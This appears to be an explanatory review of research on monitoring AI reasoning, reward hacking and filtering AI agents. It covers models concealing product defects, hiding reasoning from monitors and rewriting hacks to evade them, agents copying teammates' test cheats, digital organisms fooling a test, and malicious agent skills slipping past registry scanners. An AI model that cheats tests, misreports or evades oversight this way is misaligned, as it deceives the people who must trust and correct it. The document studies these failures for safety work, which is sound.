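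Cheating fell even though cheating openly would have satisfied the reward just as well as not cheating. Anwar and colleagues distinguish *revelation*, in which a model behaves as before but discloses what it is doing, from *replacement*, in which it changes both its reasoning and its behavior. To see which had happened, they had the damaged model write code from the repaired model's reasoning. It solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% when it used its own reasoning. The repaired model solved 48.2% from the same reasoning. So the damaged model could already turn good reasoning into correct code, and the training mainly made it write such reasoning more often. The remaining cheats were also easier to detect, which fits revelation.

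Replacement is the better outcome, but it depended on what the model could already do. Anwar and colleagues suggest that this model could reach open, honest problem-solving more easily than open cheating. If another model could reach open cheating more easily, the same reward might produce confident descriptions of harmful plans.

A second damaged model acted as a customer-support agent. It had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects, and further documents about a monitor and a threat of shutdown had made its reasoning less revealing. This route was also indirect, because no reward had acted on the reasoning, but two other models the researchers tried did not learn the same concealment. After the repair, the agent denied known defects 25% of the time, down from 56%, and the monitor caught 93% of those denials, up from 40%. Undetected denials therefore fell from about 34%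 of answers about defective products to about 2%. The results varied widely between runs, and 200 steps before the end the denial rate had been lower, at 14%. Before it was trained on the documents, the model had denied defects less than 1% of the time.

The third repair was to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, after training had shortened its reasoning to save computation. The information reward recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on a set of science questions and kept 80% of the saving. But here a language model scored monitorability by judging whether the reasoning was complete and easy to follow. That score is a legibility filter, so this result is weaker evidence than the hidden tests provided in the coding experiment.

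### Better information, and who can read it

The reward also helped undamaged models. On three collections of harmful requests, it made the safety of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses easier to predict from its reasoning. Unsafe responses became rarer on two of the collections, but on the third, SORRY-Bench, they rose from 21.9% to 22.8% even as one monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 61% to 66%. A model's reasoning can therefore become more informative without its responses becoming safer, and only checking the responses themselves would reveal this.

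A model might also learn to game the new reward. Anwar and colleagues tested this in the earlier paper by training GPT-OSS-120B with prompts that described the reward, including one that explained how to exploit it. The model repeated its answer in its reasoning more often than under ordinary prompts, but a judge found deliberate gaming in about 1% of cases, and the reward rose only modestly. In the Lean task, where the reward had led to a lot of copying, the monitor was about as accurate after the researchers deleted the copied text, so copying doesn't explain the gains.

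A more serious gap is that the model supplies the probabilities in the formula, so reasoning counts as informative if it helps the model predict the output, even if no one else can use it. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't discourage such private reasoning. To look for it, they added the information reward while training a 3-billion-parameter model to solve simple equations and lead a monitor to expect a wrong answer. In one of five runs, the model stopped trying to mislead the monitor and solved nearly every equation in plain steps. In three, it partly succeeded at both tasks. In the remaining run, which used different monitor instructions, the monitor could not follow the reasoning, and the information estimate was the highest of the five.

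That last model did very badly at the equations, so private reasoning greatly reduced its performance. A more capable model might lose less. The information reward avoids one version of the problem, because there is no particular monitor whose blind spots a model could learn. It still leaves open whether people and other models can read the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues suggest computing the probabilities with a different model, so that reasoning only the first model understood would earn no reward, but they haven't tried it.

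In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts that were identical except for one addition, such as a suggested answer or pressure to misrepresent a fact. They trained models to explain how the addition affected their reasoning. One of their three methods used reinforcement learning with rewards from language-model judges. In the other two, the model learned from a copy of itself that received extra guidance. All three methods generally improved detection, including with monitors not used in training.

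Fu and colleagues also found that a standard measure of detection can greatly overstate how much a monitor catches. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 80% of the time when the prompt suggests it and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The suggestion then accounts for about half of the wrong answers given when it is present. If a monitor reports the suggestion's influence in half of those answers, the standard measure is 50% divided by 50%, a perfect score. But the monitor might have picked the answers that the model would have given anyway, and so detected none of the real influence. They therefore also calculate a lower bound, which is zero in this example. For one small model, training raised the score based on the standard measure by 12 points on one task but lowered the score based on the lower bound by 6. The two measures are equal if the model never gives the wrong answer without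 the suggestion, so tasks of that kind avoid this uncertainty.

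## Reasoning graded by accident at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally graded reasoning while training models they later released. These accidents are a kind of natural experiment on models far larger than those in the controlled studies, where researchers graded reasoning on purpose.

### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only some customers could use at the time. A technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes, or attempts at a task. In some cases, a model trained to predict people's preferences also received the reasoning. The error affected only training on office work, on operating a computer through its screen, and on a small set of science and engineering problems.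 It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two other cases. A separate error in training Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, where they may have had more influence on the finished model. Claude Opus 4, an older model, also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

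Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gave new estimates for six models, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report* on the blog thezvi. The last column below, calculated from those estimates, gives the chance that a random sample of 100 episodes would include at least one with exposed reasoning.

| Model | Episodes affected | Chance of finding one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
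| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% Anthropic gave in April, perhaps because the new one counts only episodes that Anthropic later used for training. The true figures may be higher, since Anthropic previously believed it had removed almost every source of leakage and then found more. According to Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic calls the 2.7% a lower bound and has introduced controls intended to bring the share below 0.1%.

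Redwood Research argued in the spring that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have exposed the error, and that a few hours' work on Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 could have revealed it before it reached Mythos Preview. That seems right if 8% of episodes were affected, but if the share for Opus 4.6 was only 0.2%, 100 samples would probably have missed it. Redwood also suggested an automatic test that would change only the reasoning in a recorded episode and check whether the reward changed. Such a test can cover many more episodes, which is necessary for finding rare leaks. A leak affecting 0.1% of episodes takes about 3,000 random samples to find with 95% probability.

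### Changes in Claude's reasoning

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons, though one result suggested that it might have. In SHADE-Arena, a test of secrecy, a model must carry out a hidden side task along with its main task without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. On a second test, which Anthropic thinks is closer to how its own staff use the model, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.

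By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic had concluded that the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, although it saw no evidence that the model's reasoning had become less faithful. The SHADE-Arena result alone is weak evidence of that damage, because Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessor and may simply have been better at controlling what it wrote. Comparing it with a copy trained without the error would separate the two explanations. Comparing Claude models with different amounts of exposure is a poor substitute because they differ in many other ways.

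Even a Claude model with no exposed episodes would not be a clean comparison. Anthropic trains new models early on with transcripts from older ones, which were trained the same way, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. It also filtered some of these transcripts with tools that could read the reasoning. A new model could therefore inherit a habit of leaving things out of its reasoning, even without another grading error.

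Redwood Research suspects that ordinary training did more than the accidental grading to make Claude's reasoning less open. Its researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their thinking than OpenAI's models. One likely reason is that training on Claude's answers also shapes its reasoning, because Claude doesn't sharply separate the two and sometimes thinks in the answer itself.

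Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview's safety did not depend on the model's reasoning being complete. Anthropic says that reading a model's reasoning does not reliably detect attempted harm in general. It claims only that if a topic doesn't appear in the reasoning, the model probably isn't thinking about it in a long series of steps. In one experiment, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, so its choice of words apparently didn't hide useful information. This test can't detect a thought that the model never wrote down. But Redwood expects that exposing reasoning to grading mostly changes what a model mentions, and does little to help it solve hard problems without writing anything. If so, Anthropic's weaker claim largely holds despite the error.

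### OpenAI's investigation

OpenAI built a system to detect when training exposes a model's reasoning to graders, ran it on past training runs, and found that graders had seen the chains of thought in part of the training of several recent models. A grader is a language model that reads the record of an attempt, called a trajectory, and gives it a score that counts towards the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's findings. Redwood's article about Anthropic had praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding this mistake, so the models' behaviour had evidently not revealed it.

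OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects. For one of its two main lines of evidence, it compared the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with the scores of graders that couldn't. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning and had slightly different instructions, so seeing the reasoning made about as much difference as a small change of wording.

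The other evidence came from a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the 13 evaluations behind the score, which span 24 environments and cover behaviour such as cheating on a coding task or relying on a hint. OpenAI also retrained one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unchanged. This is the closest thing in either company's disclosures to a comparison with an unaffected model, but OpenAI did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

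OpenAI also ran several experiments that deliberately put pressure on a model's reasoning during training, for example to sound more confident. The amounts of training it tried were not enough to change the properties it measured, even though all but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any released model. Redwood Research found this compelling for properties like confidence. It judged that the whole investigation removed about 80% of the concern that news of the accidental grading had added about deploying these models.

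### Admissions that could disappear unnoticed

Most of the remaining concern is about things a model says rarely. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had expressed a wish for power in one of every 1,000 chains of thought that the grader read, and the grader marked it down each time. In 10,000 graded trajectories, seeing the reasoning would change 10 scores. Redwood Research thinks two graders with slightly different instructions might plausibly disagree 3% of the time. That would be 300 disagreements, give or take about 17 by chance, so 10 more would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

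Unlike random disagreements, those ten penalties all discourage the same kind of statement, so the model might still stop making such statements over a long enough training run. The monitorability score would hardly change, because the model would reason as openly as before about cheating, hints and everything else the tests cover. OpenAI acknowledges that many properties remain untested and that its tests are less informative when misbehaviour is rare. Even a large loss in one tested area could be hard to see. If the score were a plain average of 24 environments, a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 in one would lower it by less than 0.02.

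Whether so little pressure could change a model depends on how much training there was. In this scenario, the penalty affects

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

of all trajectories, or 15 in a million. Redwood Research gives a figure ten times as high, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic. The higher figure is correct for another case it considers, in which seeing the reasoning changes 1% of the grader's scores. Redwood supposes that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The 1% case would then affect 1.5 billion tokens, plausibly more than almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability. The rare admissions would account for 150 million, which makes the comparison less worrying but doesn't settle it. OpenAI knows the real volume but keeps it secret for commercial reasons.

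Redwood estimated a chance of about 3% that training had made the models suppress admissions of this kind. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that the scenario above was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may well have read enough trajectories, or used other models to check enough, to notice if a model mentioned a wish for power in one of every 1,000. They would be more likely to miss rarer or less alarming statements.

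Redwood Research thinks that even if the suppression did happen, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do serious damage. The bigger problem would be losing early evidence that the model had bad aims. Later models trained on its outputs might also inherit both those aims and the tendency to leave them out of their reasoning.

It would be unfair to fault OpenAI for not ruling out effects of every size, since no investigation of this kind can, but it could rule out smaller effects than it has so far. Redwood asked for how much seeing the reasoning changes a grader's score on average, as a fraction of the normal spread in rewards, which would be a more sensitive measure than counting disagreements. It also asked OpenAI to repeat its experiments on properties closer to the worrying ones, such as whether a model occasionally mentions bad intentions. A researcher could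 train a model to make a known number of such statements, penalise them weakly, and count how many are left.

### Weak pressure on large models

Unlike the monitors in the controlled experiments, the graders at both companies were presumably meant to judge how well the models did their tasks, and received the reasoning by mistake. OpenAI's steady scores are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a developer graded reasoning deliberately. Anthropic evidently expects deliberate grading to have a large effect. It decided not to train Mythos Preview directly against a monitor of its reasoning, even to measure how well the model could keep secrets, because it thought the training would make the model unrealistically good at keeping them.

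Anthropic put stronger pressure on a different monitor, which it uses to look for reward hacking during training. It took transcripts of hacks that this monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less noticeable. A single rewrite never brought a hack below the level Anthropic would treat as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic considers this setup unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train against the monitor. The test also measures only whether the model can disguise finished transcripts when instructed to, so it doesn't show what training would lead the model to do.

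The disclosures also don't show whether the models' conduct got better or worse. Both companies mainly asked whether the reasoning still revealed what a model was doing. Even if accidental grading did no damage, the reasoning could still be unreliable, because other parts of training can damage it too. Redwood Research thinks that training on older models' outputs, and the spillover from rewarding answers, could plausibly matter more than the tiny share of trajectories in which OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning. It warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on keeping reasoning out of the reward.

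Outsiders also have to take much of the evidence on trust. OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft and added answers to its most important questions, but Redwood says the evidence would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of choosing it selectively. The evaluation group METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked from the report alone, so they could not check the count of exposed episodes themselves. METR expects different terms for future reviews. A reviewer checking claims like these would need the training records, the true volume of training and, ideally, a second copy of the model trained without the leak.

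## Selection among agents without training

A developer who worries about training against a filter could instead discard every agent that fails and copy the ones that pass. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, this would leave 875, 20 of them harmful, so the harmful share would fall from 10% to 2.3%. But if the filter misses those 20 every time, running it again won't remove them.

The outcome then depends on whether harmful agents get copied more or less often than harmless ones. If they get 10% more copies in each round, they will outnumber the harmless agents after 40 rounds. If they get 10% fewer, their share will fall to about 0.03% in the same time. The filter no longer affects the outcome in either case. This calculation also assumes every copy is exact. When copies vary, selection can produce ways of passing the filter that no agent had at the start.

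### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

In digital evolution, researchers study digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for computing time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of experiments that surprised the people running them. In one, Charles Ofria of Michigan State University was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. The organisms could run faster, and so replicate faster, by performing certain tasks. To isolate their robustness to harmful mutations, Ofria tried to block every mutation that made them replicate faster.

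Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the rest. Replication rates held steady at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. They passed the test and then replicated faster in the main population.

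Ofria changed the test so that its inputs followed the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because some organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing. The test halves the number of these fast mutants once, but the survivors replicate faster in every round. Suppose that ordinary organisms double in number each round and the fast mutants triple. Of 100 fast mutants, 50 survive the test, and two rounds later they have 450 descendants, while 100 ordinary organisms have 400.

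Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This measured the organisms' behavior directly, in the environment that mattered. It was feasible because replication is easy to count, unlike most harm that an AI agent might do.

Random mutation and deletion produced this result without training or any organism that could plan. It also shows that behavioural checks can be evaded, since Ofria's test ran the organisms and measured what they did. However, the set-up strongly favoured evasion, because the trait Ofria was trying to remove produced more offspring. Lehman and colleagues also chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often selection goes wrong in this way.

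Another of their accounts involves GenProg, a system that repairs software by breeding variants of a program and favouring those that pass more tests. In one set of experiments, many clearly broken variants suddenly received perfect scores. One variant had deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the test then gave full marks to it and all its peers. The scores no longer separated good repairs from bad ones, and the researchers discovered the problem only by inspecting the programs.

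### Agents that copied a teammate's cheat

AI agents that can read one another's work may also learn from it how to pass, even if no one copies or deletes any agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each a session of an existing model. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, so any agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated.

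Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of the programs their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled each program accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it included only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The 4% baseline may also be too low, because teams with honest records may have had problems that were harder or less tempting to cheat on. A later experiment is cleaner because Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw.

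| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example therefore made most agents of all three models cheat. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did, so this difference may not hold in other settings.

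Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat offers little protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record also cheated. In another, adding a line that said an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Both measures reduced cheating but left a lot of it. One likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows the next agent how to pass a test that every honest program fails.

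Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before the check had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when the record showed it as accepted.

To test how far one cheat could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' latest code without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest agents posted no warnings, compared with 12% when they did. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

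Nobody selected agents for passing or changed the models' parameters, so the cheating spread by imitation rather than inheritance. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The gap was smaller when a fresh agent received only its predecessor's notes, at 39% compared with 32%. A developer who replaced every cheating agent with a new copy of the same model would probably gain little if the new copies could read the old record.

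The experiments show how a filter can select the examples that agents learn from. Since correct programs failed the faulty test, almost everything the automatic check accepted was a cheat. A third of agents cheated in the first round, and if the teams' records had shown only accepted work, agents in the second round would have seen almost nothing but those cheats. Vaid did not try this, and suggests that future experiments test whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread. It is also unknown whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if they ended up in a model's training data, which could pass the cheating on to the model itself.

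### Scanning in skill registries

A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an AI agent how to do a task. People share skills through public registries, and registries that scan submissions select among skills rather than whole agents. The largest body of evidence concerns ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026.

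In *ClawHavoc* (2026), the security company Koi reports checking all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and finding 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. In *ToxicSkills*, another security company, Snyk, reports scanning 3,984 ClawHub skills and confirming 76 as malicious.

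In February, OpenClaw announced that it was scanning all skills published to ClawHub with VirusTotal, an antivirus scanning service. According to The Hacker News (2026), ClawHub automatically approves skills rated benign and flags suspicious ones. Researchers have since searched the registry again. *MalSkills* (2026) presents a detector and reports a manual check of everything it flagged. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) provides the registry's own automated verdicts as of 31 May.

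| Search of ClawHub | Skills covered | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | under 7.7% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *MalSkills*, March | 37,858 | 230 | 0.6% |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

The searches in this table used different methods and definitions, so the table does not show that scanning nearly eliminated malicious skills. The share in Koi's first count was six times as high as in Snyk's, although the registry was small in both cases. *MalSkills* counts only what its own detector found and its authors confirmed. Koc and colleagues say they are not estimating how common malicious skills are. The share can also fall because the registry grows. Between Koi's two counts, it fell by more than a third while the number of malicious skills more than doubled.

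Better evidence supports a narrower effect. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that ClawHub has removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious. But the group found five harmful skills that the registry had not blocked between February and May, which OpenClaw deleted after Unit 42 reported them. Two closely followed a pattern found in more than 300 skills from the February campaign, so the scanners had missed a known pattern. Another seemed designed to evade scanners, though a different company had publicly identified it in March. The last two made money for their creators by influencing agents' financial actions or recommendations, which an antivirus product may not treat as malware.

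Other registries have had similar trouble. *MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills, including the 230 on ClawHub, in three registries that already had security checks. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) covers 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and identifies 82 that hid a malicious purpose behind legitimate functions. Many of the other skills its detector flagged were not disguised. Some attackers evidently have little need for disguise, just as some old spam persisted after filters could catch it.

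A single scanner's verdict is also unreliable. For *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two people label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. A positive label meant that a skill needed human review, not necessarily that it was malicious. The three scanners' true positive rates ranged from 22% to 61%, but these figures apply only to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly. Across the registry, the scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all checked.

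Using several scanners catches more than using one, but a registry that removed every skill with a warning would lose more than half its catalogue. Koc and colleagues found that at least one scanner had flagged 52.8% of skills, and that 82% of those were flagged by only one. The registry's final verdict was "suspicious" for 37.8% of skills, including a television controller by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The controller was a genuine tool, but it didn't disclose some of the ways it could receive commands, so they interpret the verdict as a reason to review a skill before trusting it.

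Running the skills gives a clearer answer. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 98,380 skills in two other registries. They used static analysis to pick out 4,287 candidates, then ran those in isolated containers with fake credentials. 762 behaved suspiciously, and manual review confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries removed all 157. The true number could be higher, because Liu and colleagues did not run the other 94,093 skills.

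A single actor was responsible for 54% of the confirmed cases. *MalSkillBench* (2026) likewise finds that 703 malicious skills from ClawHub came from a few large campaigns. Removing hundreds of skills may therefore affect only a handful of attackers, who can change their methods or publish again. Telling whether scanning has made the surviving malicious skills more evasive would require applying the same behavioural check to random samples from before and after scanning began, which none of these searches did.

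### Inheritance, imitation and market choice

In Ofria's experiment, the trait that passed the test was part of the organism, so every exact copy had it. A rare trait can take many rounds of copying to become common, but inheriting it doesn't depend on what the copies see. Deleting the carriers works if the check finds them all, but any it misses can repopulate the system, as Ofria's fast replicators did.

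Imitation can be much faster. In Vaid's teams, one accepted example could change most agents' behaviour in the next round, although the only trait those agents shared was a willingness to copy. That willingness varied greatly between models. The behaviour faded when the example was gone, so cleaning up a shared record may help more than replacing the agents that read it.

People's choices determine which skills spread in a registry. Xiong and Zhang found that the top 10% of ClawHub skills had 47% of all downloads, so the average skill in that group had about eight times as many downloads as the average skill outside it. Removing one popular malicious skill could therefore prevent more harm than removing hundreds of unused ones. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs, a security research group, found one family of malicious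 skills with 1.7 million downloads. Downloads don't show how many people used a skill, but they probably indicate potential harm better than the number of listings does.

Market choice would favour safe skills if users could recognise harm and avoid it. There is little public evidence that they do, since 78% of ClawHub skills had neither a star nor a comment. Popularity did not reliably predict whether a skill would stay listed, either. Xiong and Zhang compared the June listings with those still visible in July and found that none of seven simple features, including downloads, had a stable association with staying listed. The association with downloads reversed when they considered only older skills.

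A passing verdict might make matters worse if users treat it as a recommendation, but none of these studies measured its effect on downloads. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a case where this could have happened. In November, the company AIR Security found a malicious skill still listed in a registry with passes from three independent audits. The skill was part of a campaign whose original account was already gone, but 487 public code repositories still contained the malicious files. Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies made by other users. Ofria stopped the fast replicators by following each line of descent, and a registry would likewise have to trace the copies of a malicious skill, because removing the original leaves them in place.
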